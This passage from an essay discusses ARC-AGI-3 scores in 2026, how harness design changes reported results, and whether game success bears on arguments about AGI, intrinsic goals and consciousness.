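In a game with five levels whose weights add up to 15, a machine that completes the first three using as many actions as people do scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. If it needs twice as many actions, each level counts for a quarter as much and the score drops to 10%. A machine that completes just the first level, with twice as many actions as people, scores about 1.7%.

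People can solve all of the games, but The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1% when the test appeared, so most of them can hardly have got past the first level at a reasonable speed. The models' scores then rose quickly.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the best at launch | ARC Prize's | 0.37% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC Prize's | 7.8% |
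| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | ARC Prize's | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | ARC Prize's Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | ARC Prize's Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The set-up, or *harness*, is the software that passes the game to the model and returns the model's moves. It makes a great difference because it controls what the model can remember. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that the Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long records so the model can keep using them.

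OpenAI complained in July that the official test had been discarding its model's reasoning after each action. This seems reasonable, since a person who forgot her own thoughts after every move would also do badly. OpenAI says the new settings tripled its score, but that explains only part of the difference between the official 7.8% and its own figure of 38.3%, which is nearly five times higher. The rest may come from the choice of games, since OpenAI ran its own test and presumably had to use the public ones. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it uses one standard approach for every company's models to keep the comparison fair.

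Harnesses can also help in ways that have little to do with general intelligence. The Decoder's report on the launch mentions a custom harness that scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The harness evidently had built-in knowledge of the first game or similar games. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% is therefore better than its 99.9% for comparison with other models' scores, although the 99.9% may better indicate what the model can do when it remembers its own work.

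Much of the difficulty behind the low scores at launch seems to have been in seeing the grid rather than in working out what to aim for. *DiG-bench* (2026) reports an experiment with five new games that imitated the logic of public ARC-AGI-3 games but used short strings of text instead of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five, whereas an early version of the same model had scored 0.37% on the original test. The two results are not fully comparable, because some of the original puzzles depend on spatial relations, and clearing a level is easier than clearing it in few moves.

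People disagreed about what the scores meant long before Astra. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, the newsletter writer Alberto called the 7.8% both scandalously bad, because he said people reliably score 90% or more, and scandalously good, because the previous GPT model had scored 0.43% three months earlier. Astra's success has not settled whether it is generally intelligent, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* does not claim that the model is AGI.

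The results count against the coconut argument. Roli and colleagues said that a machine could succeed only by luck if it faced a chain of discoveries, none of which followed from the others. Astra's score of 62.7% is too high to be luck. If Astra completed every level with the same efficiency, it needed only about 26% more actions than people who were new to the games, since (1/1.26)² is about 0.63.

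They count for much less against the claim about intrinsic goals. ARC Prize lists "goal-setting" among the abilities it tests, and describes it as identifying a state to aim for when rewards are sparse. But the game's designer has already set the goal that the player identifies, and the player is expected to try to reach it. A machine may not even have to infer the whole goal. *VISTA* (2026), which describes a system for playing these games, gives the prompt it used, which tells the model to complete the game in as few actions as possible. The model still has to discover what completing the game involves, but the prompt has already given it the aim of doing so.

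Jaeger could also rightly call these games a small world, because a grid has a fixed number of squares and the player has only a few permitted actions. The scores don't show that Astra could run a household. But the problem is still ill-defined for the player, who doesn't know which features matter or what to aim for. The regress that Jaeger described should arise in these games too, and the better models get past it with goals that somebody else assigned.

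No score on a test like this could refute the claim about intrinsic goals. Roli and colleagues consider the objection that experiments may be unable to distinguish a sophisticated imitation of agency from real agency. They answer that their theory is still preferable because it explains an organism's self-repair as well as its behaviour. That is a good reason to use the theory in biology. But in their view, a machine could perform every human task and still lack general intelligence. Anyone who defines AGI by performance can therefore accept most of what they say about organisms and disagree only about what "general intelligence" means.

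### Consciousness

Denton's "greater" power was conscious reflection, and Kurzweil accepted that performance may not be evidence of that. The neuroscientist Anil Seth also separates consciousness from intelligence, but in 2025 he argued that consciousness probably depends on being alive. In his account, the brain's basic task is to predict and regulate the state of the body, and emotions and moods are how that regulation feels from the inside. The regulation extends down to the metabolism of each cell, where, unlike with a program and a computer, one cannot separate what the brain does from what it is made of. Seth presents this as a hypothesis, and he doesn't infer from it that machines can't be intelligent. If he is right, Denton had a better case about experience than about ability, and a machine might pass every test Kurzweil proposed without feeling anything.
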